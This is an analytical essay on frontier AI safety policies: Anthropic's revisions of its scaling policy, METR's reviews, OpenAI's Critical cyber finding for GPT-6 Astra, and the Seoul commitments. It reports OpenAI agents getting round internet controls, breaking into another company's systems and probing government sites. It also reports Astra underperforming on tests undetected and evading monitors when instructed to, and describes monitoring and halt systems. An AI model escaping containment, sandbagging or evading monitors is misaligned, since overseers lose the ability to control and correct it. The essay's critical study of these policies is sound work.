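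Anthropic also promised two new kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets dated goals for improving its safeguards. Anthropic calls these public goals on which it will grade itself, not "hard commitments", and says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't meet it. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from Anthropic's models and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals would create much of the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the board, must also approve.

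A much narrower promise to delay survives in Appendix A, which covers three situations:

- If Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.
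- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

The appendix therefore requires a delay when Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its rivals are careful. It does not require one in a close race against a careless rival, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for changing the policy.

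### The charge of a broken promise

Anthropic gave three reasons for giving up the old structure. First, it often could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, so it had only a weak case to put to governments and competitors. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found that security able to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promise in name by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the purpose of the policy.

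Anthropic also argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If the most careful of three closely matched companies stopped for a year while the other two went on, it could no longer do safety research on the most capable models or show that a careful developer can compete. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace.

Critics replied that a promise to pause is only worth anything when pausing requires a sacrifice. PC Gamer called the pause commitment Anthropic's "defining safety promise" in its headline, and Anthropic's own staff had helped create that impression. In October 2023, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger published an essay titled *RSPs are pauses done right*. The pause was also meant for exactly the case where the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic had recognised from the start that one company might be unable to achieve the later safeguards,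 so it can't treat that difficulty as something it learned by 2026.

Anthropic could not have known in 2023 how little governments would do. It had expected their help and did not get it, which is a better reason for changing course than the difficulty of the safeguards. But version 2.0 already allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor was passing a threshold without equivalent protection, provided that it publicly acknowledged the danger. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses for safety while others press on, "has not yet arisen". So Anthropic removed the promise before it needed to use the exception it had written in advance.

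Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, defended the new version. He felt pressure there to declare its models below the thresholds, which is an argument for the change. If a company must stop its main business when it declares a threshold crossed, the people who judge the evidence have a strong reason to find it insufficient. A company that can admit its model has a dangerous ability and carry on may describe its models more honestly. But the admission then has less serious consequences for the company and protects the public less. Letting outsiders judge the evidence would also relieve the pressure, without giving up the pause.

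The old policy also had effects that outlasted its promise. GovAI, a British research centre on AI governance, points out that such frameworks became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. The promise may therefore have done some good even though Anthropic later withdrew it, but those who relied on it have a right to complain.

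### The right to revise

Anthropic has always called the policy a living document, and GovAI lists regular updates among the commitments in the first version. The board must approve each change after consulting the Trust, and the company publicly records the differences. Anyone who read the 2023 policy carefully knew that it might change, so the February revision did not break the policy if "broken" means that the company violated the written terms.

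But that defence implies that Anthropic could have abolished every safeguard the day before a model needed it and still kept its word, as long as the revision was properly approved. Most people who heard "we will pause" did not understand it as "we will pause unless our board decides otherwise first". A right to update a policy most naturally covers better tests, clearer definitions and corrections to mistakes. Removing the central obligation is closer to cancelling a promise than to updating it, even when the reasons given are honest.

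Anthropic could make its next promise stronger and still keep the right to change it. It now has to publish a new version of the policy only by the day that version takes effect. It could instead wait six months before any loosened rule took effect, or keep applying the old rule to models already in training. Outsiders would then have time to object, and the company could not loosen a rule to avoid a trigger it expected to reach the next month.

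The timing of the withdrawal makes Anthropic look less sincere. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, though it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not. But a sincere company might also not notice that a promise is unworkable until it is close to having to keep it. Anthropic was at least open about the timing, saying it was restructuring the policy before it reached the higher levels.

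### Defining a doubling

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. None of the revisions restored the general promise to pause.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarified the threshold for automated AI research, and stated that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought fit |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers |
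| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons as AI that can replace scarce experts |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Revised the research threshold again, and guaranteed completely unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff |

Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the current policy on 2 December. Version 3.2 had strengthened outside oversight by giving the Trust new powers, but version 3.4 allowed the company to show some evidence to fewer of its own people. Anthropic explained that the evidence could be highly sensitive and that the company was growing.

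The research threshold changed most. In version 3.0, a model met it if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the pace, which is a stricter test because doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the pace of progress.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. The first is for its models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the normal rate, if AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to speed up further. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would have expected without much help from AI and the fastest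 sustained rate it had seen without such help.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two normal years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which multiplies effective computing power by 3 × 3 = 9. A company progressing at double the rate would therefore multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81 in one year, not by 18.

In version 3.4, Anthropic also clarified that steady or slowing progress doesn't meet the threshold, even if AI is making that progress far faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic wanted to catch the start of recursive self-improvement, in which better AI builds better AI at a growing rate, and admitted that this had been hard to define. The exclusion suits that purpose, but it means that AI could do most of a company's research without triggering the threshold if something else, such as a chip shortage,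 slowed progress by about as much as AI sped it up.

### METR's reviews

By mid-2026, the important judgements depended on data that only Anthropic had, and METR, an independent evaluator, had begun to check them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's first Risk Report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR objected to the sample size and to how Anthropic had framed the questions, and thought the results were weak evidence about the overall risk.

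Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August, covering its models as of 15 July, one week after the latest definition of the threshold took effect. In the public version of the *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

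METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then, and it criticised the public report for understating the acceleration. It calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private report. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July.

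The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than anyone's uncertainty about the figure. Anthropic's public statement was accurate about its central estimate, but "roughly two, and possibly above it" would have been more informative. The 37% in the Parkfield alert plan was also falsely precise.

The August judgement also shows how far the standard of proof had moved. In May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed a threshold. In August 2026, it privately thought it might plausibly have crossed the threshold for AI research. The 2025 standard would have required it to declare the threshold crossed, but it did not. Under the newer policy, the test is whether Anthropic has determined that it meets the threshold, which gives the company the benefit of the doubt.

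On the same day in November, METR published the much larger study of Anthropic's pace that led Kokotajlo and his colleagues to bring their dates forward. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse data. Using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale, METR estimated that the models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

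Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The estimate is therefore too imprecise to show by itself whether Anthropic had passed an exact doubling, but it makes a large acceleration likely.

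METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and say what kinds of evidence were missing. Readers learn more than they would from Anthropic alone, but they have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

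Access has varied between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but it did not do so or redact anything. A company's right to veto reviews still reduces the assurance they offer, because the public never hears about the ones it blocks.

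### November 2026

Anthropic's announcement that it had met the threshold appeared in an unusual place, the registration statement it had filed to sell shares to the public. Zinner traces the wording through three versions. In the original of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. By then it was also warning that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had determined that it met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

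The day before, in the document accompanying its new model Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because this one concerned a single model and the other concerned the direction of the company's research. By then, Ajeya Cotra of METR had read her colleagues' report alongside the policy and thought the threshold had "already been crossed", as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

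It makes sense to let expectations trigger a safeguard because benchmarks measure finished models. By the time they show faster progress, the research that caused it is months old, so a company that waited for proof would be deciding how to protect work it had already done. The officials' plan at Parkfield similarly depended on a warning signal, which never came.

However, a trigger based on expectations makes an if-then commitment partly a forecast, with a forecast's weaknesses. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence that it could not share. If the acceleration doesn't come, outsiders will find it hard to say that Anthropic was wrong. They also can't tell now whether Anthropic should have made the same announcement in August.

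### What the policy required at the threshold

Version 3.4 did not require Anthropic to stop training. The company had planned to record all critical AI development and have AI search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It had also planned ambitious security projects, thorough checks of its models' behaviour and better methods for finding ways round its own safeguards. Anthropic launched the security projects by April, and *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October it finished an automated system for testing its safeguards against biological weapons, almost three months before the target date. These are real achievements, though a company that sets its own goals can choose ones it expects to meet.

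The policy also requires at least one full outside review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers can't judge the report's conclusions. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and must see the report with almost nothing removed. Until November, the review was optional. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested a review of the August report but did not.

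Anthropic could argue that the review is not yet compulsory because none of its existing models counts as highly capable. A model counts if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the research threshold, and the November announcement was about the pace of progress and future models. That argument would rest on a poor reading of the policy, which describes the threshold as reflecting its definition of highly capable models. Even if the review is optional, Anthropic should want it if it is confident in its reasoning.

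Appendix A's promise to delay is even less likely to apply. It applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that all such competitors have contained the risk. Anthropic will probably have neither, because several companies are close together in capability and much of their work is secret. Anthropic said that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications", and that it would publish further reports.

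The older policy would have required much more. Version 2.2, in force until February, had a similar threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, measured against the years 2018 to 2024. If a model reached it, Anthropic would have had to hold the model back or put in place at least ASL-4 security, meant to stop states from stealing its weights. The definitions differ, so nobody can say for certain that the old threshold would have been met in November, but the commitment Anthropic withdrew in February was about to become burdensome.

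Anthropic's leaders still warn about the danger. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed voluntary steps the company had taken. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the share filing as showing that Anthropic will host outside evaluators but will not slow down alone. He also reads it as describing a business plan that depends on AI improving AI, which is the process the threshold was meant to detect.

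## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the release of GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before having to keep it. OpenAI still had a similar promise in August 2026, when it found that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might be capable of the most dangerous kind of cyberattack described in its policy. It stopped some of the work, added safeguards and released the model 27 days later. OpenAI had to act on its commitment, but OpenAI itself decided whether it had done enough.

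### High and Critical

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, well before any model came near the top thresholds. OpenAI applied the April 2025 version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), to Astra. This version covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability and sets two thresholds for each.

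| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives meaningful help to someone with basic training who wants to create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process with connected equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from only a general goal |
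| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer | Is a superhuman research scientist, or delivers a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI can't release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it must protect the model with strong security while developing it. A Critical model also needs adequate safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. Mowshowitz, reviewing the original version in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, liked the separate thresholds for release and further training. A model that can break into well-protected systems is dangerous inside the company as well, because someone could steal it or it could attack the company's own network.

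If a model reaches the Critical level in any of the three abilities, OpenAI says it will "halt further development" until it specifies safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework sets out detailed security controls for High models but none for Critical ones. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework again before it had any.

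Automated tests give the first sign that a model may have reached a threshold. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders weighs the results with other evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and can do so without the group. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. Changes to the framework go through the same process, so OpenAI's leadership can loosen a rule without the prior board approval that Anthropic requires.

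The April 2025 version also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements for a kind of ability if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system of that kind without comparable safeguards. Fear that a rival will soon build one is not enough. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. This clause is stricter than a plain right to match competitors, although OpenAI would be the judge of whether the overall risk had grown. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra.

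### From the first finding to the release

That summer OpenAI was dealing with both Astra's test results and a series of incidents in which its AI agents got round controls on their internet access or went beyond their instructions. In July the agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in that breach. The table separates the steps OpenAI took because of the Critical threshold from those it took because of the incidents.

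| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| July | Paused research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then restarted them case by case | Incident |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and paused internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security | Threshold |
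| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training of its latest models | Mostly the incident |
| 18 August | Disclosed that its largest planned training run was on hold (it restarted on 28 August) | Both |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical | Threshold |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with its strongest cyber functions limited to a small group of testers | Threshold |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | Incident |

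The cause of the two-week pause is the hardest to establish. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for models that OpenAI intended to release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited the July breach, the finding about Astra and rapid progress in its research. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company told journalists the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the breach. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had paused training after the breach to harden its training systems. The later account is more convincing, because the pause also covered models other than Astra, and the Critical threshold did not require OpenAI to pause their training.

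OpenAI also had more than one reason for the new monitoring. Automated detectors monitor a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI estimated that this takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. It required the monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests with tools in any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its best released model at the time. Because of the finding about Astra, it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Much of the additional computing power would therefore have been needed even if Astra had stayed below the threshold.

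### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra, though many people understood the framework as a promise to stop. Fortune described the framework as committing OpenAI to pause development once a model reached the Critical threshold. On 7 August OpenAI paused only the activities that did not meet its new security requirements, and by 18 August it reported that "a significant number of workloads" were still on hold.

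OpenAI can defend this from the framework's text. In early August it could not rule out the Critical level but had not confirmed it, and the framework requires extra safeguards, not a halt, for a model that might reach that level. By the time OpenAI confirmed the rating, it could argue that it had specified the Critical standard needed to end a halt. The promise itself is weak because OpenAI writes the standard that allows it to resume. Its August and September announcements list many controls but set out no Critical standard as detailed as the published one for High models, so outsiders had little to check the controls against.

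The safeguards raise a similar problem. Under the framework, OpenAI must choose how to measure each safeguard and what level counts as good enough. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, a large improvement on Sol's 59%. Roughly one request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, leaving separate detectors to catch it. OpenAI did not say in the announcement what refusal rate would have been too low.

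OpenAI released the model two days after confirming its rating, but the release was less rushed than that suggests. OpenAI had been preparing since at least 7 August, and had said it would ask government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model, so some outsiders may have seen it well before September. However, OpenAI announced the Critical rating and declared the safeguards sufficient for release in the same post, so the public learned of the confirmed rating only once the model had been cleared. If OpenAI had published the rating and its evidence a month before deciding on release, critics could have challenged the safeguards while the decision was still open.

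OpenAI did make real sacrifices by delaying research and part of the release and by spending scarce computing power on monitoring. Demand for Astra was so heavy by 11 September that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI also acknowledged that the restrictions would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. But OpenAI gave no original release date in these announcements, so outsiders can't tell how long the threshold delayed the model.

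The July breach makes OpenAI's slowdown weaker evidence of sincerity, because any company whose models had just broken into another firm's systems would have reasons to slow down, whatever it had promised. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news story reposted by Rep. Lieu's office, reports that lawmakers were already pushing for an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Suppose a sincere company would act as OpenAI did 90% of the time, and an insincere one would do so 60% of the time after such a breach. A listener who initially thought the company 50% likely to be sincere should then raise that estimate to 60%, not to the 75% of the earlier example. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's conduct should earn it more trust than Anthropic's activation of safeguards in May 2025, which required little sacrifice, and less than if OpenAI had slowed down without a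 scandal.

### How strong the evidence was

A company that rates its own models has a reason to rate them too low. OpenAI chose the highest rating, which is some evidence of honesty, although a reputation for building dangerously capable models can also attract customers.

OpenAI had substantial evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it broke through the defences of a well-protected web browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. The threshold refers to "many" such systems, so OpenAI had to extrapolate from a few. But waiting until a model had attacked many critical systems would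 have defeated the purpose of the threshold.

All of this evidence came from OpenAI. In its announcement, OpenAI did not name the browser or operating system, or include any findings from the government agencies and safety organisations that it had said in August would test Astra. Readers therefore had to take the most important results largely on trust.

OpenAI measured the benchmark scores with the fuller access it planned to give approved defenders, so they don't predict how often criminals would succeed with the version most customers would use. But the threshold is about the model's ability, and the framework calls for testing a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons. If no catastrophic attack follows Astra's release, OpenAI's results will make it harder to claim that the model was never dangerous.

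OpenAI may have recognised the Critical level too late. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) reported this concern on 25 July, two weeks before the finding about Astra. The experts' argument was reasonable, because models that break into another company's systems on their own come close to carrying out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI maintained that its earlier models, including Sol, were only High. The safeguards were off during the July test, but that doesn't rebut the experts' argument, because the threshold is based on what a model can do without safeguards.

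OpenAI can cite Astra's large lead over Sol on the test built from recent flaws. However, the main model involved in the July breach was an unreleased research model of about Sol's size, and Sol's lower score doesn't prove that either model was below the threshold. The dispute depends on the meaning of words such as "novel" and "hardened", which OpenAI had not defined precisely enough for an outsider to settle it.

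### The pause in September

OpenAI paused a second time because an agent in training had reached the internet on 20 September through a flaw in the network's settings, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's later safety document. The pause was unrelated to Astra's rating. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking.

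Many readers saw a different explanation at the time. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story from 27 September, linked the pause to the behaviour of OpenAI's agents on federal websites. OpenAI had disclosed that behaviour only hours before the pause became known. The two accounts probably differ because OpenAI announced the pause about five days after it began. The company said it would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again.

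The September pause shows that a company may stop work without a written promise to do so. It also let outsiders check a smaller commitment. In August, OpenAI had written that if its monitors raised a top-priority alert and staff could not show within 30 minutes that it was false, they were expected to pause the activity. On 20 September, the monitors detected the agent within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. Unless the alert fell below the top priority, the company missed its deadline by about two hours. The rule named an action and a time, so it allowed a more informative test than most of the framework does.

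OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop its research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, introduced in November, that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The output also stops if the system itself fails. But the 35 seconds don't include the time staff take to decide, so the system can't make up for slow or hesitant staff.

### What has been added to the framework

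On 18 August, eleven days after the finding about Astra, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. It had written in 2025 that it expected to make an update before any model became Critical, so the revision was planned but late. OpenAI also kept applying the old definition to Astra. Both facts weaken the suspicion raised by announcing a revision when the top level was at issue for the first time.

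OpenAI had a good reason for the change. It had designed the framework mainly around models and agents it planned to deploy, but the July breach came from a research model it did not intend to release. A company could meet every requirement for release and still have an accident in training. In August, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

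OpenAI does not appear to have replaced the Preparedness Framework, though it has supplemented it with other documents. No new version is among the posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page. In May, before the incidents, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit new laws, and called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to put the practice into rules.

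OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, is the fullest account of the framework so far. OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages, and a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

- **Research:** OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet count on a model in training to behave as intended. Frontier training has no internet connection.
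- **Use by staff:** The model can reach the internet, company messages and source code, so OpenAI depends more on tests of its behaviour, on detectors that block dangerous actions, and on monitoring.
- **Public release:** OpenAI adds outside testing for its most capable models and investigates misuse afterwards.

OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence of safety falls short of its standard, 日本時事新聞 reports. The framework requires safeguards when a model has a dangerous ability, and the newer approach also requires OpenAI to find good evidence of safety before work can continue. This added requirement is more protective when tests of dangerous ability are unreliable, but OpenAI still decides how much evidence is enough.

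The reliability of those tests is already in doubt. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for the release, OpenAI disclosed that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. When researchers told Astra to deliberately do badly in tests of its abilities, it could do so undetected, and it could sometimes evade the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI had seen this mostly when Astra was instructed to do it, and found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. But a company that commits to act when a model shows an ability needs to know that the model isn't hiding it. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI is supposed to overcome deliberate underperformance or cautiously estimate the most the model could do.

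Whether OpenAI keeps the halt rule in the rewrite may soon matter for AI research too. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes a superhuman research scientist, close to the superhuman AI researcher that *AI 2027*'s current forecast places in 2027. The threshold's alternative test is much harder to meet than Anthropic's, requiring about five times the 2024 pace of progress instead of a doubling. If OpenAI weakens the rule before a model reaches the threshold, it will face the same charge that Anthropic did in February.

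### How the press and critics responded

Reporters generally accepted that Astra was dangerous but questioned how much OpenAI would give up in response to that danger. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) treated the first announcement as a sign of how quickly AI's ability to attack computers was improving. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted that not everyone took the industry's warnings at face value, and asked whether the companies' financial ambitions would override their concern for safety.

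The August pause brought OpenAI both credit and suspicion. Fortune noted that the company had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety. In *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Axios pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, and that the industry had settled on the milder word "pacing". Anthropic told Axios that its own safeguards prevented behaviour that might call for such a pause. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) called the planned revision an admission that the rulebook was outdated, and said OpenAI was rewriting "the whole thing". OpenAI had admitted that the framework was too narrow, but had not said it would discard all of it.

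Siddiqui's September article had a more mocking headline, which referred to "pinkie promises". The article reports that at a staff meeting, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. Such an agreement would address Anthropic's argument against pausing alone, but it would be hard to reach, and each company would need a way to verify that the others had stopped.

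## If-then rules across companies, in law and in treaty proposals

Altman's idea of a coordinated pause is appealing because a promise is easier for each developer to keep if its rivals make it too. Companies made a shared promise of this kind in Seoul in 2024, and lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since given some of it legal force. So far the shared promise has done little to hold companies to their triggers. The American laws mostly require companies to keep their own commitments, which the companies remain free to weaken.

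### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. The UK government updated its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in February 2025 to add later signatories.

Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, the company had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below them. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep it below the thresholds.

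That is a strong promise, and it covers development as well as release. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. The signatories also allowed themselves to change their approaches, provided they explained the changes publicly. They set no penalty for breaking the promise and appointed nobody to rule on disputes.

By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Six of the original sixteen signatories had not: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Elon Musk's xAI had a draft ready for the Paris summit, promised a final version within three months and took about six.

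Google published its framework on time but was late in meeting another commitment the signatories had made, to report publicly on their models' abilities and limits. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's abilities and test results. Fortune (2025) reported that a spokesperson called the card "forthcoming" on 2 April and that Google had still not published it a week later. Google published the card later in April.

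Outsiders could catch these lapses because anyone can see whether a company has published a document. The promise not to develop a dangerous model is much harder to check. Anthropic's later withdrawal of its own pledge to pause is hard to reconcile with what it signed in Seoul. Anthropic could answer that its approach had evolved and that it had explained why. Critics could quote the Seoul text but had nowhere to take a complaint.

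The Seoul commitments may have been more useful as groundwork for legislation. One commentator in 2024 compared them to a voluntary agreement among water companies to assess the risk of sewage spills. The agreement might reduce spills only a little, but a government could later repeat the requirement, add a duty to publish the results, and challenge the companies to back out.

### What reviewers found

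*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Companies generally did not quantify the risk they would tolerate or specify a level of ability at which they would pause development. The scores measure only what companies wrote, so a company with a poor framework might behave better than it promised.

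Companies also differ widely in how much evidence they publish. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the tests that seven companies reported for their leading models. Anthropic described more than ten evaluations on biological and chemical weapons in detail, and Google described its own in moderate detail. China's DeepSeek, which had not signed the Seoul commitments, reported none. The institute campaigns for much tighter control of AI, but readers can check this comparison against the companies' own reports.

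Even detailed test results may not show whether a model has reached a threshold. In 2025 one AI safety researcher thought it plausible that OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had each passed its developer's threshold for biological weapons, because the models outperformed expert virologists on a test of practical virology. The researcher put the chance for o3 at perhaps 35%. No public test could rule this out, and outsiders could not tell from the frameworks which result would show whether a model had passed.

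Common triggers would make such judgements easier, because outsiders could compare companies directly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes an "emerging industry consensus" among the forum's member AI developers on the main thresholds for cyberattacks. The members have not yet written that consensus into a single rule. OpenAI has two cyber thresholds, and Google has one that matches neither.

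### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its first framework a few days before the Seoul announcement and has revised it three times. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dates from April. It calls its main triggers Critical Capability Levels and recommends a security level for each, based on a RAND scale on which higher numbers mean protection against stronger attackers.

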